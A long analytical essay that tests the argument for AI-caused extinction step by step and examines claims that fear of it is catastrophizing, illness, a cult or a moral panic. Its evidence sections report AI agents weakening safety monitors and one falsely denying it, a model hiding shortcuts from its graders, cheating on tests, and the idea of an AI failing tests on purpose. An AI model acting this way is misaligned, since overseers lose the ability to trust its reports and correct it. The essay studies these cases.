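He reported that self-improvement experiments had produced small gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. Humans had made every major design advance of the previous three years. Models had improved smoothly as companies gave them more computing power. Progress was also getting more expensive. Annual spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

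The exam scores are weak evidence, because nobody can score more than 100% on MMLU and the leading models were already close to that. El Louadi's graph of smooth progress is weaker still, because he calculated its line from the growth in computing power rather than from measured results. His formula assumes that performance improves smoothly as computing power grows, so the line would have looked smooth even if AI had begun to improve itself.

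He also argues that sixty years without a runaway cycle should make people more sceptical. He is right, but how much more sceptical depends on how likely the cycle was to appear by now if it is possible at all. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that it is possible, and thinks a possible cycle would have had a 90% chance of appearing by 2025, should lower their estimate to about 9%. If they think it would have had only a 10% chance, they should lower their estimate to about 47%. For most of those sixty years no computer could write a useful program, let alone design a better AI, so only the last few years provide much evidence.

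On misalignment, El Louadi described the known faults of current models, such as invented facts, bias and flattery, as ordinary engineering problems. He found flattery especially telling because a model that tells users what they want to hear is too deferential, which one would hardly expect of a cold seeker of power. But developers wanted truthful models and got flattering ones, so flattery is also a small example of misalignment.

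### AI that speeds up AI research

New evidence about the first link came in November 2026 from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its researchers examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

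*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they included models from other laboratories. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even those who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

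Part of El Louadi's case still holds after the study. METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. So nobody has yet observed an AI improving itself in a sustained way without human help. But El Louadi also relied on the absence of any acceleration, and METR has now reported one. Hamiel wrote in September that there was no evidence for a fast takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement. There is now some evidence for the feedback that is supposed to drive such a takeoff, though still none for the takeoff itself.

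Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the result is more alarming than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. Suppose the two used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Methods then have to improve three times as fast as before for the overall pace to double.

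Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the labour, and finding improvements three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates the necessary boost at four to nine times, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about twelve times. Cotra writes that if faster research keeps making research faster, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

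Her calculation magnifies any error in its starting number. If she had started from 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps would give a boost of a little over three. The staff's own reports are a weak check on that number. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by about 19%. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

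Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and if AI's contribution could plausibly explain the difference. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market flotation, Anthropic told American regulators that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based that judgement on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

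The announcement is therefore a forecast by unusually well-informed people. They can still be wrong, and a company selling shares has a reason to sound impressive, although it also faces legal penalties for misleading investors. Meeting the threshold also doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

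METR's other November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested what models can do. Its main measure is the time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The study found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, time horizons would reach a full working year in a little under two years.

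A computer can check the answers to these tasks, which makes them easier to train on and to grade. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the remaining bottleneck in AI research is deciding what is worth trying, models could keep getting better at programming without removing it.

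The prediction of superintelligence is an inference from a steep and well-documented trend. The trend makes the first link much more credible than it was when El Louadi wrote, but we can't tell from it whether progress will continue until AI outperforms people at nearly everything.

### What it means for an AI to have goals

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists many gaps in the argument. For each gap, she describes how the world might look if it turned out to matter, so readers can compare her descriptions with what has happened since.

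One gap concerns what it means for an AI to pursue a goal. The takeover argument is easiest to make about what economists call a utility maximizer, an agent that always does whatever best serves one fixed set of preferences. Such an agent has a reason to seek control of almost everything.

Real systems fall short of this. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees but doesn't seek more resources to do it better. Grace suggests that a robot could tidy a house reliably using many simple reflexes, without ever looking for new and strange ways to make the world tidier. Customers might even prefer that, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If so, commercial demand would produce useful AI systems with little drive to take over anything.

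If this gap mattered, she wrote, the new AI economy might consist mostly of systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Instead, companies now compete to sell agents that work towards a result for hours. But she also described a world full of systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, with no sign of wanting to reorganize the universe for Walmart's benefit. Most of today's agents fit that description, because they pursue the task they are given and then stop.

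AI systems have now been observed pursuing goals, but the claim that they will pursue one goal consistently, over long periods and regardless of the consequences, is still an inference. It rests partly on commercial pressure for more independent agents and partly on an argument that inconsistent agents have a reason to make themselves more consistent. Grace objects that nobody has measured how strong these pressures are, or how much consistency it would take to cause a disaster.

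### Goals that conflict with ours

Grace pointed out that people also differ in what they value, and most of them manage to live together. An AI's goals therefore only need to be close enough to ours, though nobody knows how close that is. She was fairly hopeful that they would be. Yudkowsky had warned that leaving a single value, such as our dislike of boredom, out of an AI's goals could produce a worthless future. Grace compared this to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but an AI that has learned from thousands of photographs almost never does.

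She worried that training might instead produce a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share our aims, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. She wrote that if the gap mattered and her hopes were justified, we would "basically get what we trained for."

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*. One of the agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of those agents had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

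Nineteen cases published by OpenAI show that agents sometimes act against their makers' wishes in serious ways. The cases do not show how often this happens, because the company chose which ones to publish and its agents complete an enormous number of tasks. They also do not show that any model had a lasting aim of its own. An agent can switch off a monitor simply because it is slowing down a task, without any secret plan. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because instrumental convergence predicts such behaviour from a system with an ordinary goal.

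Google reported evidence of concealment in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. This taught the model to keep quiet about shortcuts more than to avoid them. It discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

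Here the mechanism that worried Grace was observed in a mild form. It doesn't require the model to have meant to deceive anyone, because training rewards whatever escapes the penalty. It happened because of a mistake that Google deliberately avoids in its normal training. According to the same report, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when Google gave it opportunities to do so in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it had tried to game its own grading.

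In early December the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for several companies' agents, measured over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

This wide range is hard to reconcile with the idea that misalignment simply increases with capability, because GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models in the world. It suggests that developers' choices make a large difference. But the rates come from situations that gave the agents a chance to cheat, so they do not measure how often the agents cheat in ordinary use. Cheating on a task is also very different from wanting to disempower anyone.

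Researchers have therefore observed small conflicts between an AI's goals and its makers'. The takeover argument requires a large, lasting conflict that survives every attempt to train it away, and the existence of such a conflict is still an inference. The strength of that inference depends mainly on whether developers will be able to detect the problems their methods have failed to fix.

### Power that people cannot take back

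In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's strongest models could break into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, though the models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. This kind of ability, which an AI could use to gain power, is no longer speculative.

Nobody has observed an AI holding on to money, computers or access for long against determined opponents. The institute's network had no staff to notice the intrusion, disconnect machines or call the police. In the real incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, people noticed and regained control. The fourth link, that an AI could keep power, therefore depends on inferring lasting control from partial skills.

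Hamiel offers a reason to doubt that inference. People who worry about takeover often point out that AI systems are good at manipulating humans, but he replies that humans can easily manipulate AI systems too. An AI is easier to stop if its opponents can trick it, but criminals can also trick it, and a superintelligence may not share this weakness of today's models.

### How everyone would die

RAND, an American policy research organization, has made one of the few detailed studies of the last step. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would refute it. They examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, an engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate if it tried, but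 did not estimate how likely it is to try.

The researchers found that humanity would be hard to wipe out because there are so many people living in so many places. They thought that even an all-out nuclear war, with its fallout and darkened skies, would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, and an AI would then need some way to reach those who had isolated themselves. Changing the climate seemed more capable of killing everyone, since some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, but somebody would have to make and release enormous quantities of them without being stopped.

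In every scenario, the AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get help from people while hiding its purpose, and keep running after people were gone. The researchers judged this immensely difficult and expected most routes to take long enough for people to respond, but they wrote that they "could not rule out the possibility."

Hamiel quotes that sentence as an example of how experts never completely rule out destruction, which he says lets others inflate a minuscule probability. He is right that failing to rule something out is not evidence for it. But the study didn't find that the probability was minuscule, because it didn't estimate one. It also tested only three methods, all known to humans.

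Gary Marcus complains in both his September rebuttal and his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that nobody explains how everyone would die. Hamiel advises people to always ask "how" when someone predicts extinction. In his experience, the answer is usually that a sufficiently powerful AI will just figure it out, which he calls "magic, not technology." He also finds it absurd that, in the thought experiment where an AI turns the world into paperclips, nobody would notice the factory running out of control.

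Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it is often possible to predict an outcome without predicting the route to it. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. A beginner who plays chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program, will lose, but nobody can name all the winning moves in advance without being able to play as well as Stockfish. Their book tells a story in which an AI called Sable destroys humanity, but they present it as an illustration and expect the real events to be different.

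This is a good answer to the demand for an exact plan, but a weaker reason for confidence. We know Stockfish wins from its record over many games in which both sides start with the same pieces. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The AI might also start with very little, and even Stockfish can lose to a decent player if it starts without its queen.

The chess example also fits the fourth link better than the fifth, because a player can lose with most of his pieces still on the board. Predicting that a cleverer opponent would beat us doesn't show that it would kill every one of us.

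Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for the extra step. They say an AI that controlled the world's industry might cover the land with factories or overheat the planet for its own purposes, and people would die out as a side effect, as many species have because of us. RAND's study is less relevant here, because it considered an AI that sets out to cause extinction while people can still resist. Once an AI had won, extinction could take centuries. But the AI would have to care so little about people that it would not leave them even a small part of the planet, so the argument still depends on what its goals would be.

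Of the five links, the last has the least evidence. People have observed one species displacing another, but applying that pattern to AI is an inference by analogy, and the specific ways everyone might die are still largely speculation.

### Whether anyone can test the argument

The investor Marc Andreessen raised a more general objection in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, calling the belief in AI doom unscientific. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that we were getting into a danger zone.

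Nobody can test the whole argument, because confirming it would require human extinction. Many other warnings about disasters also can't be confirmed unless the disaster happens. Engineers judge whether a dam is safe by measuring seepage and cracks, and they know beforehand which readings should worry them. Andreessen's question is fair if it means that people who predict an AI catastrophe should also say which measurable warning signs they expect.

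Both sides need to do this, because they tend to agree about the measurements so far. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides mostly disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts.

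Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and appear to agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects new attacks to lead to new defences, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug.

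Evidence can bear on both questions, though a fact about today's models may not change either man's view much unless he has said in advance what he expected. The sample is limited to a single podcast, and about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to supply.

A harder version of the objection concerns what Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Bostrom argues that an unfriendly AI might behave well on purpose until it was too strong for people to stop. It might even fail tests deliberately to hide how capable it was. If so, good behaviour during repeated tests in a closed environment would not be evidence that the AI was safe to release.

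Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this reply to one in the philosophy of religion. Atheists often argue that some suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not allow it. Sceptical theists answer that we understand too little to infer this, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Both replies are that we can't infer how things are from how they seem when a mind much greater than ours is involved.

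This reasoning can lead to absurd conclusions. If you cannot tell whether suffering serves some greater good, you have no clear reason to help a child you find tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn could similarly leave us unable to decide how to deal with machines. If an AI can hide its abilities perfectly, then IBM's Watson might already have been a superintelligence when it competed on a quiz show.

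Danaher sees two ways to respond. We could treat this conclusion as absurd and go back to trusting careful tests, as we do with other technology. Past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, but we sensibly expect it to. Or we could accept the conclusion, in which case we should be more worried than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether. Danaher leaves the choice open, and he stresses that reasonable concerns about AI could survive his criticism.

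A test result is evidence of safety to the extent that a dangerous system would have been unlikely to produce it. Good behaviour from a weak model is fairly informative because a weak model would be bad at faking it, but the same behaviour from a superintelligence would be much less informative. Unless skill at deception appeared all at once, clumsy attempts should come before expert ones. Watson left no trace of such attempts. Researchers at Google could detect their model's unspoken shortcuts, so for now people can observe and measure concealment.

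This makes the treacherous turn partly testable, but only while researchers are better at detecting deception than models are at hiding it. A long decline in detected deception would be good news if methods for examining the inside of a model confirmed that the models were deceiving less. Without such methods, researchers couldn't tell whether the models had become more honest or better at lying.

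For each link, it is possible to name things that should change a reasonable person's estimate:

| Link | Observations that should raise the estimate | Observations that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superhuman AI | Models choose fruitful research directions by themselves, and progress keeps accelerating without a matching rise in computing power | Time horizons stop growing for several years despite heavy spending, or models stay poor at tasks that need judgement |
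| It pursues goals | Agents keep working towards an aim after their task has ended, or carry it from one task to another | Companies get the same work from systems that follow fixed rules and leave the planning to people |
| The goals conflict with ours | More capable models misbehave more, or bad tendencies return after developers thought they had removed them | Misbehaviour keeps falling as capability rises, and examination of the models' inner workings confirms the change |
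| It gains power we cannot take back | An agent keeps money or access for weeks while skilled people try to remove it | Defenders reliably detect and expel the strongest models in realistic exercises |
| Humanity dies out | Automated industry can maintain and expand itself without human workers, or a study finds a method that no refuge would survive | Machines stay dependent on people, or studies of many more methods keep finding survivors |

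Some of these observations would come early enough to act on. An agent that nobody could dislodge might not.

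## What critics mean when they call the concern unhealthy

People who call the fear of AI extinction unhealthy may mean that worried people are making a thinking error called catastrophizing, that they have a mental disorder, that they have joined a cult or an end-times religion, or that they are caught up in a moral panic. Someone can fit one description without fitting the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence. For example, a psychiatrist could examine a worried person for a disorder, but nobody could find a moral panic by examining one person, because it happens to a society.

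### Catastrophizing

The psychotherapist Albert Ellis introduced the word "catastrophizing" in 1962. According to the review article *Pain Catastrophizing*, he meant an "irrationally negative forecast". Another review, *Understanding Pain Catastrophizing*, gives the thought "it is the end of the world" as an example. People who have this thought are usually upset about something much smaller, but people who fear AI extinction mean it literally.

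Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, described a similar habit of always thinking of the worst and expecting it to happen. Pike, Serfaty and Robinson (2021), in *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire*, distinguish two mistakes that often go together. People may overestimate how likely a catastrophe is, as when someone with panic disorder mistakes a racing heart for a heart attack. They may also exaggerate how bad an event would be, as when someone treats a social rejection as a disaster.

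It is hard to exaggerate how bad it would be if everyone died, so in the case of AI the charge has to be about likelihood. *Catastrophizing and Risk-Taking* defines catastrophizing as overestimating the probability of a catastrophe, so a critic who says that Hubinger is catastrophizing is saying that "more than 10%" is too high. The critic would first have to show this from the evidence about the five links, because the accusation is only true if the estimate is wrong. Even then, a single mistaken estimate would not show a habit of expecting the worst.

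Michael Shermer argues that the fear is out of proportion. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes a message in which he told Yudkowsky that people were far more likely to die from lightning, collisions with deer, peanut allergies or burning nightwear than from AI, and added, "Quit stoking irrational fears." Comparing probabilities is the right kind of argument. But Shermer's comparison relies on records of past deaths, and a danger that hasn't yet occurred has no such record, so the same comparison would have ranked nuclear weapons below lightning before August 1945.

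Beck and his co-author Gary Emery also defined catastrophizing more loosely, as "dwelling on the worst possible outcomes" of any situation that could turn out badly. This definition is about attention, so someone can meet it without overestimating the danger. A fire inspector dwells on the worst outcomes for a living, and nobody thinks the inspector is ill, because the dwelling has a purpose and stops at the end of the working day. A person who can't stop, and who achieves nothing by it, has a problem even if their estimate of the danger is right.

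The takeover argument looks a little like an interview devised by the psychologists Vasey and Borkovec, in which a person sets out a worry as a series of steps and says how likely each one is. Pike and colleagues report that worriers produce more steps than other people, and more catastrophic ones. But Carlsmith also broke a danger into steps and estimated how likely each one was, and engineers do the same when they study how an aircraft might crash. To tell whether someone is worrying or analysing, you have to look at how well each step is supported rather than count the steps.

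Some critics use the word to object to the effects of the concern, rather than to an error in thinking. The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, complain that this kind of catastrophizing "sells too well." They think talk of annihilation makes biased algorithms and lost privacy look trivial and steers money towards philosophers who study distant threats. They could make this complaint even if the danger were real, though it would then be harder to argue that the danger was getting too much attention.

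Pike and colleagues regard catastrophizing as a way of thinking, not a diagnosis. It is common among people with anxiety or depression but also found in the general population. They developed a questionnaire to measure it in five online studies with 734 participants, and found that answers about catastrophizing grouped separately from answers about anxiety and worry. Anxious people often expect the worst, but someone who expects the worst is not necessarily ill.

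### A mental disorder

LeCun calls Amodei "deluded" and Hamiel calls the laboratories an "AI psychosis factory," but neither is using these medical words to give a medical opinion. Psychiatrists have, however, begun to study the fear of AI. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) reviews research on distress about learning new tools, losing work, surveillance by machines, machines that seem human, and the survival of humanity.

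Jo, a psychiatrist in South Korea, concludes that AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis. It is better understood as a reaction to stress, which can trigger or worsen anxiety, depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder in vulnerable people. The evidence that it directly causes any of these conditions is limited. Clinicians still have to decide whether a particular patient has a valid concern or an illness, and Jo's advice comes down to three questions:

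- Is the fear in proportion to the threat? A realistic worry about a technical or social risk is different from one that is persistently excessive.
- Can the patient still test the belief against reality? A fear may have valid grounds, or it may have become fixed and unrealistic, so that no evidence will shift it.
- What is the fear doing to the patient's life? Warning signs include lost sleep, worse results at work or college, withdrawal from other people, avoidance of anything to do with AI, and suicidal thoughts.

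The question about proportion is much harder to answer for extinction than for most fears. If a translator is afraid of losing her job, a psychiatrist can find out what is happening to translators' jobs. But to judge whether someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is too afraid, the psychiatrist would need to know the real probability, and AI researchers disagree widely about it. Psychiatrists can still use proportion to identify extreme cases, such as a patient who is certain that a chatbot will end the world this week. For most worried people, they would have to rely on the other two questions.

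The same difficulty affects treatment. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a therapist helps the patient examine the evidence for a frightening thought and find a more balanced one. Jo's example is a patient who thinks "AI will completely replace my job" and learns to think that AI may automate some tasks while human judgement remains important. Jo also recommends teaching patients to see AI as a tool they can understand and manage rather than an uncontrollable threat. That may be true of the chatbot on a patient's phone, but researchers disagree about whether people could control a superintelligence, and a therapist cannot settle that question.

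Other treatments Jo describes don't require the therapist to take a side. In acceptance and commitment therapy, a patient learns to notice "I am having the thought that I will fail because of AI," which puts some distance between them and the thought. The therapist then asks what the patient could usefully do today while still anxious. Jo also suggests choosing a few reliable sources of AI news and not searching for more at bedtime. A patient could follow all this advice and still think the danger is real.

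The AI researchers Yann LeCun and François Chollet have warned that talk of doom may make people depressed. That harm would come from hearing the message, and it could occur even if every speaker were mentally healthy.

### A cult or a religion of the end times

The best-known version of the cult charge comes from Andreessen (2023), who wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that California had produced thousands of cults and that "AI risk" had become another, with "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult." Millenarian groups believe that a great transformation is coming, after which the faithful will enjoy a purified world. Andreessen took a definition from Wikipedia and matched each part to AI. In his version, the transformation is the arrival of AI, the dramatic events that can change the world are AI bans and air strikes on data centres, and the believers will at least hear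 everyone admit that they were right.

The Panacea Society, a real millenarian group, is a useful comparison. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes how it began in the English town of Bedford in 1919. Its members believed that their leader, Mabel Barltrop, was the daughter of God and that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford. The last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012 after spending most of her life waiting for Jesus to return and expecting to live in the garden with him forever.

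Kline looked forward to the great event and expected to survive it, whereas people who fear AI extinction want to prevent an event they expect nobody to survive. Andreessen has to stretch the definition to fit them, because the purified new world in his account is one where AI is banned, which would be much like the world before AI.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had earlier used the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a different group. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, studied popular science books about robotics and AI, especially those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson list four beliefs that he found in them:

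- Mind and body are opposites, and so are machine and biology.
- Biological minds are a disappointment, because they learn slowly and then die.
- A glorious new world of computation will put this right.
- People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines, and so escape death.

These are promises of salvation. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci explains that apocalyptic believers are "fundamentally optimistic" because they think the end of this world will bring a better one. He says Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films, which show the end without the new beginning, are more correctly called "eschatological," a word for anything about the last days. By this standard, the takeover argument is not apocalyptic either, because it promises no better world.

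The comparison with religion is stronger when people combine the fear with a hope. Some of those who think a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone also think an aligned one would cure ageing and abolish death, so superintelligence could bring either damnation or paradise. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recounts a talk in which the software developer Maciej Cegłowski called AI doomerism "Religion 2.0," with its promise of immortality and a home-made god. He also compared AI risk to string theory because it was "completely inaccessible to experiment." Part of the subject is now accessible, since developers run experiments on how models misbehave.

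Religious patterns are easy to find if you look for them. An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes the typical stages of an apocalyptic story, including a prophetic warning, a period of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, and a rescue. An astronomer who warned of an approaching asteroid and asked for a mission to deflect it would be telling much the same story.

AI enthusiasts can look religious too. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) suggests that AI research itself is a kind of millenarian project, because its ultimate goal always seems to lie in the future. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* describes the backlash against the AI-risk "cult" as turning into "its own religion of the engineers." Andreessen's essay promises every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love."

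A better test of a cult is how its members treat doubt. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, says that doomsday cultists don't question their own predictions, and she expects "AI doomers" never to admit that they were wrong. That is a fair challenge to anyone who predicts disaster by a certain date. But she defines a doomer as someone who makes up scenarios, offers no evidence for them, has read or watched too much science fiction, and claims that only he and a chosen few can save us. This definition excludes anyone who offers evidence, so it can't be used to show that the people she calls doomers have none.

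The word "cult" might still describe particular groups whose members defer to a leader or lose a great deal by leaving. It does not accurately describe everyone who takes the risk seriously, since the many researchers who did so in the 2024 survey have no common leader.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, complained that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" doesn't answer the question of whether AI will kill us all. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for that to happen. He is a little unfair to Andreessen, who does argue that AI is code, isn't alive, and so doesn't want anything. This is an objection to the second link, and the passage about cults that follows doesn't make it stronger or weaker.

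Some people who worry about AI accept part of the charge that such worry resembles religion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei urges readers to avoid "doomerism," which includes "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way." He writes that some of the least sensible people got the most attention in 2023 and 2024. In his account, they made a backlash inevitable by using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and by demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He is equally wary of people who treat AI as a prophecy of salvation.

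Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling," presumably because people who are sure of doom may stop trying to prevent it. This does not describe Yudkowsky and Soares very well, since they are campaigning to prevent it.

He also says the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He thinks they assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from human writing. This only partly reassures him, because a model might decide, for instance, that it was playing a video game that it could win only by exterminating humanity. He considers misalignment "a real risk" and thinks it would be absurd to dismiss it.

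Zvi Mowshowitz objects in his own *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei is striking down anyone who "speaks too plainly" or seems too weird. He has a point. The fifth link is "everyone dies", which will remind people of scripture however carefully someone has reasoned their way to it. To show that a particular person is thinking religiously, Amodei needs to point to how they reason, since their conclusion alone isn't evidence of it.

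### A moral panic fed by stories

Andreessen also describes the fear as a moral panic, which he defines as "a social contagion" that convinces people a new technology will destroy society or the world. He says electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics, and he recommends Pessimists Archive, a project that collects examples. He grants that a panic may start from a legitimate concern, but argues that it then inflates the concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly.

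Jacobs wonders whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm and, if so, where those people are in the archive. A collection of false alarms can show that they are common, but not what share of all alarms were false, because it leaves out the ones that were right.

Critics offer several explanations for how the panic spreads. The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz's main explanation is that "fear sells, and we are afraid of the unknown." In Freethink's *Technology expert tells us why the AI “doomer” narrative is all wrong*, his interviewer compares us to ancient people who looked into a dark wood and imagined monsters, and says that echo chambers amplify the fear. Kantrowitz also suspects that large technology companies benefit from the fear.

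Hamiel puts more weight on science fiction. A story needs something to go wrong, so people have often seen robots turn on their makers, and he thinks this makes the outcome seem likely rather than just possible. He complains that many people suspend their disbelief for the story and never resume it. He adds that worried people live in bubbles where they hear mostly from each other. Those who write for an audience may also suffer from audience capture, making more gloomy predictions because these bring them attention.

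In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) mostly blames journalists. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. No one seemed curious, either, about how Hubinger arrived at his 10%, which Ball says seems "plucked out of thin air." Ball believes both men were sincere. He also objects to reports that the OpenAI model had "gone rogue," because they draw attention away from the company. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the company's engineers had switched off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

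Ball's complaint about numbers applies to reassuring ones too. Kantrowitz says the chance of AI robots incinerating us "anytime soon" is "very, very low," but he doesn't show a calculation either. He reasons that AI can't really generalize beyond its training data and that nobody is giving it access to nuclear codes. The first reason looks weaker now that agents have found security holes their own makers had missed. The second still seems sound, but it concerns only one way people might die.

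People learn this fear from stories and news reports, but that is weak evidence that the fear is unhealthy. Jo describes a theory by Li and Huang in which people acquire a fear of AI from direct experience, seeing or hearing about harm to others, information about the risks, or uncertainty itself. Nobody can learn to fear human extinction by living through it, so the fear has to come from information, imagination or uncertainty, as does fear of a large asteroid.

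Science fiction might even add to the danger. AI models learn from many stories about AIs rebelling against humanity, and Amodei thinks these stories could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and cause it to rebel.

The charge of moral panic is most convincing when applied to September 2026. Public alarm rose very quickly after Coxon's posts, although he had presented little new evidence. When concern grows so much faster than the evidence, contagion is a reasonable explanation. That explanation is less convincing for researchers who had worried about extinction for a decade or more, when few people were listening.

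### Three invented people

Nadia, an AI researcher, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. She has written down what would change her mind, and she sleeps well. Tom, a student, also thinks the chance is 10%. He lies awake until four reading about AI and has stopped going to lectures. Arthur is certain that AI will kill everyone within five years. He talks about it cheerfully, holds down a job and has never lost sleep over it.

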